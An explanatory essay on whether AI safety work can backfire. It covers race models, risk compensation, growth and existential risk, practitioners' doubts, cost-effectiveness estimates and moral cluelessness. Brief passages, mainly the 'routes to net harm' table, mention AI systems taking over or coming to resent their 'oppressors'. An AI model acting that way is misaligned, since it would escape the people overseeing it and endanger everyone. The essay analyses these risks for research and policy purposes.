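A larger µ means skill counts for more relative to cutting corners, and it always lowers the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches in which a team gains little by skimping on safety. They were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities increases the risk. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. In the last case, the leader can take precautions only up to the point where the runner-up could gain by taking fewer, so it takes few when the runner-up is close. Safety evaluators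 supply this kind of information when they publish how capable each company's models are, although doing so may also build trust and so lower enmity.

The model does not include safety research, but one can add it by assuming that a new method multiplies the winner's chance of disaster by k, whatever precautions the winner takes. The same calculation then gives a total risk of 1 − kµ/(en) as long as the teams still take some precautions, so a better method, with a smaller k, raises the risk. For example, two teams with full enmity and µ = 1 choose s = 0.5 without the method and run a 50% risk. If the method removes a fifth of the danger, they cut s to 0.25 and the risk rises to 60%. The risk peaks at 67% when the method removes a third of the danger, because the teams have then dropped every precaution. Further improvements lower the risk, but it falls below the original 50% only when the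 method removes more than half of the danger.

### Waiting until the technology is safe

The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies safety improvements directly. In its model, two rival states are developing a technology such as an AI weapon, and each gains knowledge over time, through three levels. At the third level, a state can use the technology without danger. Before then, it can wait, deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The strongest version is the most likely to win the contest but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, where e is between 0 and 1, and −1 if there is a disaster, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

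One of their numerical examples sets e at 0.3, gives the weaker version a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and gives each state a 25% chance per period of reaching the next level. Solving the model shows that if the states are tied at the middle level and the strongest version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster, both deploy the weaker version, and the race ends in disaster about 9% of the time. If safety research cuts the 22% to 18%, each state does better by deploying the strongest version, and the race ends in disaster about 19% of the time. Researchers would have to cut the strongest version's chance of causing a disaster to about 8% to make the race as safe as it was at 22%.

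Stafford and colleagues assume that the states settle on the least dangerous behaviour consistent with their incentives, so the result doesn't depend on their failing to coordinate. It also holds when the disaster harms only the state that caused it, and when there are more than two competitors.

In this model, safety research backfires only when competitors are holding back from the most dangerous version of the technology and a small safety improvement is enough to make them deploy it. Bitter enemies deploy that version anyway, so making it safer reduces the risk. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire when enmity is low, although lowering enmity never raises the risk.

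Risk also depends on position in the race. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can be careful. The danger comes from a competitor that badly wants to win and is behind, but still has a chance if it cuts corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. People played a simplified AI race, and those who lagged behind showed a stronger tendency to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. The players were not running companies, so the study is better evidence about the psychology of falling behind than about how any developer would behave.

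Based on the model, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until the results can make a powerful weapon much safer, or work first on making a weaker version safe so that states choose it instead. They give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments that these weapons are safe enough while substantial risks remain.

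### Risk compensation and the evidence from roads

The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* attributes the reversal to "risk compensation", the tendency of people to take more risk when an action becomes less dangerous. Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the loss. Researchers have studied it most closely in drivers.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment that American regulators had required in new cars since the 1960s. He concluded that it had not reduced total deaths, because drivers had responded by driving more dangerously, and a rise in deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars had offset the fall among people in them. Later studies have mostly found smaller offsetting effects. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on seat-belt use across the United States and found that wearing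 belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. But a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s found that drivers with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without them, and drove more aggressively.

Drivers may compensate more for better brakes than for seat belts because they can feel better brakes whenever they drive, but notice a belt's protection only in a crash. If so, safety work that makes a product visibly better behaved, such as RLHF, should lead to more compensation than work that limits the damage after a failure. But the road evidence suggests that compensation usually cancels only part of a safety gain, while in the race models it can outweigh the gain.

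### A worked example

Suppose a developer chooses how much performance x to get out of its technology, from 0 to 1. It gains bx, and the chance of a disaster is rx², where r measures how dangerous the technology is. A disaster costs the developer L. It therefore chooses x to make

bx − Lrx²

as large as possible. Another unit of performance brings in b and adds 2Lrx to the expected loss, so the developer stops when b = 2Lrx, which gives x = b/(2Lr). The chance of a disaster is then b²/(4L²r). Since r is in the denominator, safer technology means more risk.

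With b = 1 and L = 10, cutting r from 0.2 to 0.1 raises x from 0.25 to 0.5 and doubles the chance of a disaster from 1.25% to 2.5%. The chance keeps rising until r reaches 0.05. At that point x is 1 and the developer can't add more performance, so further cuts in r reduce the risk. The risk returns to 1.25% only when r falls to 0.0125, a sixteenth of its starting value.

More risk need not make society worse off, because society may share the gain. Suppose it gains bx too and loses S in a disaster. Its net benefit is then

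(b² / (4L²r)) × (2L − S)

as long as x is below 1. If S is less than 2L, which is 20 here, the improvement helps society despite doubling the risk. If S is more than 2L, the benefit is negative and the improvement makes it more so.

| r | Performance chosen | Chance of disaster | Net benefit to society if S = 15 | Net benefit to society if S = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25% | 0.063 | −0.125 |
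| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.025 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| 0.0125 | 1 | 1.25% | 0.813 | 0.625 |

The gap between S and L makes the improvement harmful. *To regulate or not* (2019) also models an AI race, in which unsafe developers move faster but bear the risk of a setback themselves. If nobody else were harmed, S would equal L and a safer technology would always help. In a catastrophe that killed everyone, L would be large, but S would also include everyone else's lives. A law that made developers pay for more of the damage would raise L, and doubling L cuts the risk to a quarter. Racing raises b, the reward for extra performance, and doubling b quadruples the risk.

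The example also suggests why drivers might compensate less than racing developers. It assumes that each extra unit of performance is worth as much as the one before, but drivers gain less and less from going faster. Suppose instead that the gain is b(x − x²/2), which levels off as x approaches 1. Cutting r from 0.2 to 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 now changes the chance of a disaster from 0.8% to 1.1%, 1.25%, 1.1% and 0.8%. The risk rises much less than before, and it starts to fall once the developer passes half of full performance. A race for a large prize is more like the original example, because a small lead can be worth as much as a large one and nobody wants to stop just short of winning.

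### More competitors and a shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the danger of a disaster. The firms can race forever when the danger is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to agree to go slowly. If the model is right, safety work that reduces a high danger to a low one could remove the firms' reason to stop racing. Whether people were safer afterwards would depend on how much the danger had fallen.

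The other result, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, is that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This formalizes the objection to founding Anthropic. But the model assumes that the pool is fixed, and the argument for Anthropic relies on a different mechanism, in which a careful competitor changes how its rivals use their resources.

### Why faster growth might lower the risk

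In race models, the danger comes from speed. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up technology in general probably makes an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare) less likely in the long run. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that bets on AI.

The analysis begins with state risk, the danger of living with technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. Each level of technology has a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year. Cumulative risk is the sum, over all levels, of the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Suppose the world must pass through a stretch of technology with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. The chance of catastrophe is about 9.5% if that takes a hundred years and about 4.9% if it takes fifty. If the world stays at that level forever,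 catastrophe is eventually certain.

Acceleration can raise the hazard rate for a while, but it does not lower the chance of surviving. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it does fall far enough, moving faster brings safety sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the hazard rate might fall. Rich people value another unit of consumption less and have more to lose by dying, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Risk then follows what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising while people are poor and falling once they are rich, as some kinds of pollution do.

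In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner decides how much potential consumption to give up for safety. Long-term survival is possible under two conditions. First, a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all its growth on safety would have to become safer. Otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption collapses. Second, extra consumption must lose its value quickly enough, which in the model means that the parameter γ exceeds 1. Otherwise the hazard rate never falls fast enough. Many economists' estimates of γ are above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.

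In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, and a one-year jump would raise it by less than 0.07 points. One assumption in the break-even calculation for RLHF was that an extra year to prepare for powerful AI would cut the risk by one percentage point, about fifteen times as much. So even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right about technology in general, a fairly modest benefit from extra preparation would outweigh the gain from speeding up technology.

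### Accelerating one technology at a time

Their result holds when everything that affects the hazard rate accelerates equally, and they give a counterexample for uneven acceleration. Suppose the hazard rate is A × x, where A is technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² because safety policies and tools improve over time regardless of A. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

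This counterexample is closer to the situation of AI safety work than the main result is. Capability spillover speeds up AI but does little for pandemic detection, diplomacy or lawmaking. If the protections against AI come mainly from AI research, they speed up too. But if they come from institutions that need a certain number of years to adapt, spillover brings the danger sooner without bringing the protections sooner.

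The effect of faster growth also depends on the type of risk. Transition risk comes from developing new technologies rather than from living with existing ones. If each new technology carries its own fixed chance of disaster, speeding up development changes only when those risks arise. Stopping development permanently would avoid the later risks. If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in turn, so that the hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, faster growth adds risk.

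In the newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took this to mean that risk "is outrun" and that executives who slow down are making a mistake. But a positive risk-minimizing rate only implies that stopping growth forever would not minimize risk, and the current rate could still be too high.

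*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), applies the same distinction to the last stretch before AI surpasses top human experts. Slowing down adds months of exposure to existing models but leaves the danger of each advance unchanged, so by itself it increases risk. It helps only because safety researchers can use the time to learn things that make every later model less dangerous. Gan's scenario borrows its figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. To keep the hazard under a cap of about 1% a month, researchers would have to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57. That takes about 17 months with all the computing power devoted to safety, while a rival's progress allows at most 30 months in total. Staying under the cap is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57%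 as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

This bears directly on the overhang argument for RLHF, which also relied on late weeks being more useful to safety researchers than early ones. In Gan's model, a late pause can be better if research becomes more productive as models improve, but it cannot undo the risks people have already faced by then.

### Objections to the growth argument

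One criticism is that the paper's planner chooses for everyone and so has no rival to fear. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version of the paper, one participant argued that countries build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this, since they allow that acceleration can raise risk after sufficiently extreme policy failures. A race between AI companies might be such a failure. In the worked example, a planner bears S when choosing x, whereas a racing developer bears only L.

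According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the earlier model made consumption the source of risk, when the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. In the 2024 model, the hazard rate depends directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection. But knowledge alone may be harmless. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a review of the earlier model, points out that a civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons or advanced AI and never build them. If the danger comes from building them, governments could slow deployment while letting research continue, which a model with one speed for both can't represent.

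Another objection, from a commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, is that if risk is low today but growth would raise it to a high peak before it falls, it might be better to stop growing. The two sides disagree partly because they consider different time horizons. Suppose today's risk is 0.01% a year and passing the peak carries a total risk of 20%. A world that stopped growing would take about 2,200 years to accumulate the same 20%. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries should therefore prefer to stop, while someone who cares about the next million years should prefer growth, provided that the world really is safe after the peak.

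### Where the models meet the evidence

In these models, a safety improvement is harmful if developers are holding back, the improvement is too small to offset the extra risks they then take, and outsiders bear enough of the loss. General acceleration lowers long-run risk if most of the danger comes from technologies that already exist and protection speeds up too. None of the models provides evidence that any of these conditions holds for AI.

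The history of RLHF offers some evidence. Companies had held chatbots back because the bots said embarrassing things, and better control of the worst answers made a release easier to approve. That looks like risk compensation, but the companies were mostly avoiding embarrassment, and a chatbot's bad answers in 2022 were not a catastrophe. The RLHF case doesn't show whether the same companies would hold back a model that could cause one, or whether a partial fix would then persuade them to release it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that companies do sometimes hold back, so a partial fix could backfire by prompting a release. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need records of the models that companies chose not to release and of the safeguards that changed the decision.

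## What practitioners and cost-effectiveness models say about net impact

Without such records, people who do safety work have to judge for themselves whether its net effect is positive. Some of the best informed put the probability only slightly above 50%, and the head of one research group stepped down over the question.

### "Worse than 51/49"

In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in October 2025, the interviewer asked Karnofsky whether anyone doing well-defined safety work could be 60% confident that it helps. The interviewer thought so for interpretability, alignment and security, if the test is whether people looking back in 20 to 50 years will be glad of the work. Karnofsky agreed that 60/40 is more reasonable for goals of that size. But most people who go into AI safety hope to improve the next several billion years, and for them he said "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49",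 meaning closer to 50%, not below it. He expected the figure to shrink as people learn of more considerations, because they tend to overestimate how robustly good their actions are.

Karnofsky's odds applied only to work that changes something, and his interviewer doubted that most projects do. Some people now leave out that condition and repeat the odds as a 49% chance that his work makes things worse. Karnofsky also said that giving out bed nets against malaria is very close to 50/50 if one judges it by its effects on all future generations.

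He did think AI was worse than global health in one respect. Nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but for almost any project in AI there is a coalition that wants the opposite. He worries about AI systems taking over and about the wrong people taking over, and a measure that reduces one risk can increase the other. He also mentioned smaller accidents, such as a good safety researcher annoying someone important.

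Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, but not "by orders and orders of magnitude". His reasoning is roughly that if a project's possible good and harm are equally large, lowering its chance of success from 60% to 51% removes nine-tenths of its expected value. A cause with a hundred times the stakes can still come out ahead after that reduction, but only if its chance of success really is above 50%, and the margin is too small for anyone to observe.

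### Why Jesse Clifton stepped down

Clifton came to doubt that there was any such surplus in his own field. Until January 2025 he was executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks). In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025) he wrote that arguments had increasingly convinced him that "we are clueless about the sign" of interventions against s-risk, measured by the total suffering they can be expected to prevent. He made this claim about s-risk work, not AI safety in general, and thought it only plausible that the same holds for attempts to improve total welfare.

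He did not say the center was doing harm. He stayed on part-time to help with the handover while moving to Polaris Ventures, a funder, to lead its animal welfare grants and help with its AI grants. He thought animal welfare work was more likely to be justified on his views, though he wasn't confident it avoided the same doubts.

The other researchers on the center's conceptual team had reached a view similar to his, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, wrote that they took the arguments seriously and were probably unaware of many important considerations, but remained convinced that the mission should continue. They did not explain which step of the argument they rejected. Taylor left that August for another research group because she expected to do more good on other work for the long-term future (Taylor, 2025, *Summer Update 2025*),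 which is a judgement about priorities rather than about whether the center's work did more good than harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) later sought $400,000 for its 2026 budget.

One reader of the announcement replied that people influence the far future so little that their effects over the first hundred years or so approximate the total well. If that is right, Clifton's worry mostly disappears, but so does much of the reason to work on s-risk, since the suffering at stake is largely in the far future.

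### People who are more confident

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told his colleague Zershaaneh Qureshi that "there is a lot that can be done at the margin" to make a good outcome significantly more likely. He was presenting a book of career advice. His claim is about the opportunities available, which could be good even if many people choose badly among them.

Karnofsky expects partial improvements to help because he thinks that if careful companies' AI systems control most of the world's resources, a reckless minority will usually lose, much as criminals usually lose to the police. Each safety measure that spreads to another company then adds some protection. His interviewer objected that the worst company may decide the outcome, since a terrorist can choose the model with the fewest safeguards. Karnofsky also described a more pessimistic view, which he associates with Yudkowsky,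 in which the chance of success stays flat until safety work passes some high threshold.

Net impact may differ between kinds of AI safety work. Karnofsky imagines ten companies with similar models. If three make their models impossible to steal, a hostile state can steal from one of the other seven, so little changes. But if three make their models impossible to sabotage, the world has three systems it can rely on. Someone who wants a benefit that doesn't depend on everyone else joining in should therefore prefer work on preventing sabotage. This comparison doesn't cover the harms that either measure might cause.

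Wiblin reports that critics outside the companies worry that Anthropic's efforts to stay at the frontier encourage racing, "significantly or entirely" offsetting its useful research. Even a complete offset would make the net effect zero, not negative. Others think that working at an AI company is unethical in itself. Karnofsky compares their reasoning to the case against littering, in which people should refrain because everyone would be better off if others like them did the same. He accepts that reasoning for littering but rejects it for AI because he expects Anthropic's rivals to race regardless. This answers the charge that Anthropic is breaking an unspoken truce, but does less to answer the charge that a strong, safety-minded company attracts money to AI that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

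### Routes to net harm

An Effective Altruism Forum member who knew of no good list of ways AI safety work could backfire wrote one. Its main entries are below, with evidence from earlier research and events.

| Route | How safety work could do harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | Campaigns turn people against the cause | Regulation met hostility after the warnings of 2023, but might have anyway |
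| Concentration of power | Limiting AI to a few projects helps a would-be autocrat, while spreading it widely helps criminals | Mostly argument |
| Human takeover | Keeping AI under control leaves power with people who might use it worse | A judgement about people and values |
| False reassurance | Weak methods convince people that the problem is nearly solved | About half the safety benchmarks in one study tracked general capability |
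| Adversarial relations with AI | An AI that plays human-like roles comes to resent its "oppressors" | Text about misaligned AI made small models behave worse, a distant parallel |
| Capability spillover | Methods, recruits, money and publicity speed AI up | RLHF, and the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |

The same person worried that AI systems may turn out to have interests that matter morally. Controlling them could then be wrong in itself, and preventing human extinction would be worth less. Another worry was that the field would lose some of its integrity as it grows and becomes more professional. A reader added that the risks might prove small or easy to fix, in which case safety work would have held back a useful technology for little benefit.

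Better execution could reduce some of these harms. For example, researchers can avoid overstating their results, and campaigners can avoid making AI a partisan issue. Concentration of power is harder to address, because having fewer AI projects makes them easier to supervise but also makes it easier for someone to seize control. Karnofsky thinks that any work touching policy pushes the world toward one of these dangers or the other. He includes alignment research, since lawmakers react to how solvable the problem looks. He also doubts that giving governments the option to act later is neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office to use it.

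A list of possible harms can't settle whether the net impact is positive or negative, since someone could write an equally long list of benefits. Settling it would require estimating the probability and size of each harm and benefit.

### Counting research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned some of the most detailed estimates, which measure research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). A professor's year counts as ten QARYs, and an engineer's or doctoral student's year counts as a tenth of one.

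*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a simple case in which a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and, if so, works on robustness from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety, which counts as zero. The programme therefore produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student and 11.6 in total, or 58 per million dollars.

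The full models also account for differences in ability, topic and productivity, the chance of leaving AI, and a discount of 20% for each year that research is delayed. The resulting estimates are 340 QARYs per million dollars for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a student group at a top university, and 4.7 for a high-school fellowship. The analysts warn that most of the inputs are second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought". Switching between two plausible views about which topics matter can change a result a thousandfold.

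None of those changes can make a programme harmful, because the lowest relevance used in the examples is zero. A student who goes on to make models stronger counts the same as one who leaves research. To add spillover to the simple case, let d be the amount by which the programme raises each student's chance of a lifelong career in capability research, and let h be the harm of a year of that work, measured in QARYs. The total is then

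580 × (0.02 − d × h)

where 580 is ten students times 58 years.

| Change in the chance of a capability career (d) | Harm per year (h) | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | Not counted | 11.6 | 58 |
| +1 point | 1 | 5.8 | 29 |
| +2 points | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +3 points | 1 | −5.8 | −29 |
| −2 points | 1 | 23.2 | 116 |

The last row is for a programme that draws students away from capability work they would otherwise have done, so leaving out spillover undervalues some programmes. For the rest, much depends on h. Suppose there are 50 capability researchers for every safety researcher, each contributes an equal share of progress, and faster progress does harm only by leaving less time for safety research. A year of capability work then takes a fiftieth of a research year from the safety field, so h is 0.02. At that rate, raising the chance of a capability career by one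 point lowers the total only from 11.6 to about 11.5.

When the only harm counted is lost time for safety research, an ordinary graduate's career is unlikely to make the programme's net effect negative, but an extraordinary graduate's could. If one student in a thousand founds a company that speeds AI up, the programme breaks even when the founder's harm is 1,160 QARYs, equivalent to a safety field of 1,000 average scientists losing about 14 months. Christiano guessed a few days for his own work, so a loss of 14 months would take a very unusual founder. The estimate would change if faster progress also did harm by intensifying racing or leaving governments less time.

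### A model in which projects can backfire

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, released a model in 2023 that allows for harm. It draws 150,000 sets of values from ranges that the user supplies and calculates an outcome for each. In some outcomes a project prevents human extinction, and in others it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The placeholder inputs for a large project on AI misalignment gave it a 2.7% chance of having any effect. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good, and a backfire did 30% as much damage as a success did good. When the project has an effect, the average is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61 of a success, so the inputs alone make the average positive. At the same probabilities, a backfire would have to do more than 2.3 times as much harm as a success does good to make the average negative.

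When Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model allows for a long future, its estimate swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. In *Some notes from trying out Rethink Priorities' new cross-cause cost-effectiveness model*, a user reports that an AI project costing over $10 billion had no effect in more than 99.6% of 150,000 simulations, so it had an effect in fewer than 600. A few of those, in which humanity spreads across the galaxy, hold most of the value, so the estimate depends on which of them the computer happens to draw. Rethink Priorities found that the estimate stabilizes after billions of simulations, so someone who believed the inputs could resolve the instability with more computing time.

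A bigger problem is that the model treats its inputs as independent. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects backfire more often in worlds where humanity would expand fast, their expected value could be massively negative. Suppose the future is worth either 1 or 1,000, with equal probability, and that a project either succeeds or backfires, doing as much harm in one case as good in the other. With a 30% chance of backfiring in both worlds, the expected value is (0.7 − 0.3) × 500.5, or about +200. If the chance is instead 5% in the small world and 55% in the large one, the overall chance is still 30%, but the expected value is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) × 1 + 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.55) × 1,000, or about −50. Nobody has shown that such a link exists, but it isn't absurd, since AI strong enough to settle the galaxy might also make mistakes harder to undo.

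In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among causes. The model scores each option under eight attitudes to risk, some of which give extra weight to avoiding harm, and combines 14 worldviews, some of which ignore the far future. Extra weight on harm matters most when the odds are nearly even. If good and bad outcomes are equally large, a donor must count harm more than 2.3 times as heavily as benefit to reject a project with a 70% chance of doing good and a 30% chance of doing harm. At 51/49, counting harm just over 4% more heavily is enough.

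### Forecasters who stayed apart

All of these estimates also depend on a figure for the risk from AI, and careful people disagree enormously about it. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields, while the sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting near-term events. The worried group put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. To agree with the sceptics, the worried group would need evidence strong enough to cut their odds by a factor of about 200.

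The participants had plenty of information, and they read one another's arguments and debated them at length, but their beliefs moved little. The journalist Dylan Matthews therefore concluded that a lack of information or of exposure to other views can't explain their disagreement. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, presents it as an exploration of the limits of such collaboration. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The forecasts are also old, since the participants made them only weeks after the release of GPT-4.

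The disagreement over AI risk can affect whether a project does good or harm overall, as well as how much. Suppose a new safety rule removes a hundredth of the risk from AI but, by concentrating power, adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of some other catastrophe. Using the worried group's estimate of AI risk, the rule removes 0.2 points and does good overall, but using the sceptics' estimate, it removes only 0.0012 points and does harm overall.

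### Judgement without feedback

Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within months or years, and their skill may not carry over to far-reaching effects. Safety researchers learn whether a method worked, whether a company adopted it and whether other researchers cited it. But a project can succeed in all these ways and still do harm, and the researchers never learn its net effect.

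Even if we knew whether each safety project had done good, it would take about 100 projects to distinguish a 60% success rate from a coin toss with the confidence scientists usually ask for, and about 10,000 to distinguish 51%. Karnofsky's figure therefore means only "slightly better than even", because he could not have learned the second digit from experience.

His judgement still carries weight because it goes against his interests, given his stake in Anthropic and his advice to others to enter the field. Clifton's carries similar weight because he lost his post by acting on it. Their lists of ways to fail are also useful, however likely those failures are, because a researcher can check a project against them.

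Agreement among practitioners is weaker evidence, because people who can't tell whether the work does more good than harm have a reason to leave. If 100 people enter a field, half of them come to doubt that it does more good than harm, and 40 of the doubters leave, then 50 of the 60 people left to survey, or 83%, will believe the work is net positive.

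## Complex cluelessness: why an expected value may have no sign

Clifton's word "clueless" comes from a debate in moral philosophy that began with ordinary acts. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used our ignorance of the future to argue against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out the argument. Some acts, such as killing someone or having a child, obviously change which people will ever exist, and many trivial acts do so by leading to acts of that kind. The effects spread without any clear limit and nobody can trace them, so we can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences.

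In Greaves's everyday example, you stop to help an old lady across the road. You both arrive everywhere a little later for the rest of the day, and you delay other people in turn. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child later does is then a consequence of your stopping. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a more dramatic story, in which a priest reports that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, once saved a boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler.

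The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart hoped that an act's indirect effects would fade with time, like ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks they grow, because an act changes the identity of more people in each generation. Others have hoped that the good and bad effects would cancel out, but their total tends to move further from zero as the number of effects grows. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero. For a million effects, it will be about 800. Greaves therefore concedes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

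### Possibilities that match

She denies that this leaves anyone without guidance, because people can decide by expected value, and most unforeseeable effects don't change the difference in expected value between two acts. Helping the old lady might, through a long chain of accidents, produce a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Walking past her might do the same, and there is no reason to think either more likely. If the chance is one in a billion either way, it lowers the expected value of both acts by the same amount. Once all such possibilities cancel out, helping her has the higher expected value because she crosses safely.

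This reasoning needs some version of the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in rival possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejected the principle, and its unrestricted form contradicts itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen, the principle gives red a credence of 1/2 when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 when they are ten colours including red. Greaves concludes only that the principle must be restricted. People rely on something like it when they give an unfamiliar coin a 50% chance of landing heads, as do statisticians when they use a neutral prior to interpret a medical trial. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction, but thinks that pairs of exactly matching stories clearly satisfy it.

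Joanna Burch-Brown also replies to Lenman in *Clues for Consequentialists*, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences even though the consequences of single acts are unpredictable. A forum post with the same title as Lenman's article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that what matters is a separate question from whether we can track it, so our ignorance of distant consequences could not show that they don't matter.

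### Reasons that do not match

Matching fails in cases that meet Greaves's three conditions for complex cluelessness: people have specific reasons to expect good indirect effects, specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Charity evaluators have ranked it among the most cost-effective charities. The standard calculation counts the deaths of young children that the nets prevent but leaves out what happens because those children live.

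The most obvious further effect is on population. A child who survives adds one person for perhaps 60 years and may have children in turn, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Even if researchers settled the net effect on population size, they would still have to decide whether a larger population is good or bad. There is also a worry, which Greaves takes from Emily Clough, that when outsiders pay for front-line health services, governments provide less and citizens demand less.

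These arguments are not symmetrical, so they do not cancel as the stories about the old lady did. The case that the world has too many people rests on considerations like strained resources, while the case that it has too few rests on different ones, such as the inventions that extra people would make.

### Sets of probabilities

Greaves explores the proposal that a rational person in this position would have an imprecise credence, which philosophers represent by a set R of probability functions. Each function in R is a complete assignment of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. If the functions in R give a claim probabilities ranging from 45% to 55%, the person's credence in it is that whole range rather than any single number within it.

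The motive for the proposal is clearest in artificial cases. Berger and Das's *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision* describes a coin from a factory that makes coins of every bias. Many philosophers think it wrong to give heads exactly 50%, as one would for a coin known to be fair, because there is much less evidence about this coin. A defender of precise credences can answer that the two coins differ in how beliefs about them should change. Someone who starts out thinking every bias equally likely should raise the chance of heads to 80% after seeing three heads in a row, whereas someone who knows a coin is fair should stay at 50%. This is a reasonable answer, but treating every bias as equally likely again relies on the principle of indifference, and treating every value of the odds as equally likely would give a different result.

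Once a set of functions replaces a single one, an option has many expected values. For each function p in R, the expected value of option A is

EV_p(A) = sum over outcomes o of p(o, if A) × value(o)

Under maximality, A is better than B if EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) for every p in R, and the two are equally good if their expected values are the same for every p. An option is permissible unless some available alternative is better than it. When A has the higher expected value under some functions in R and B has the higher value under others, the options are incomparable and both are permissible.

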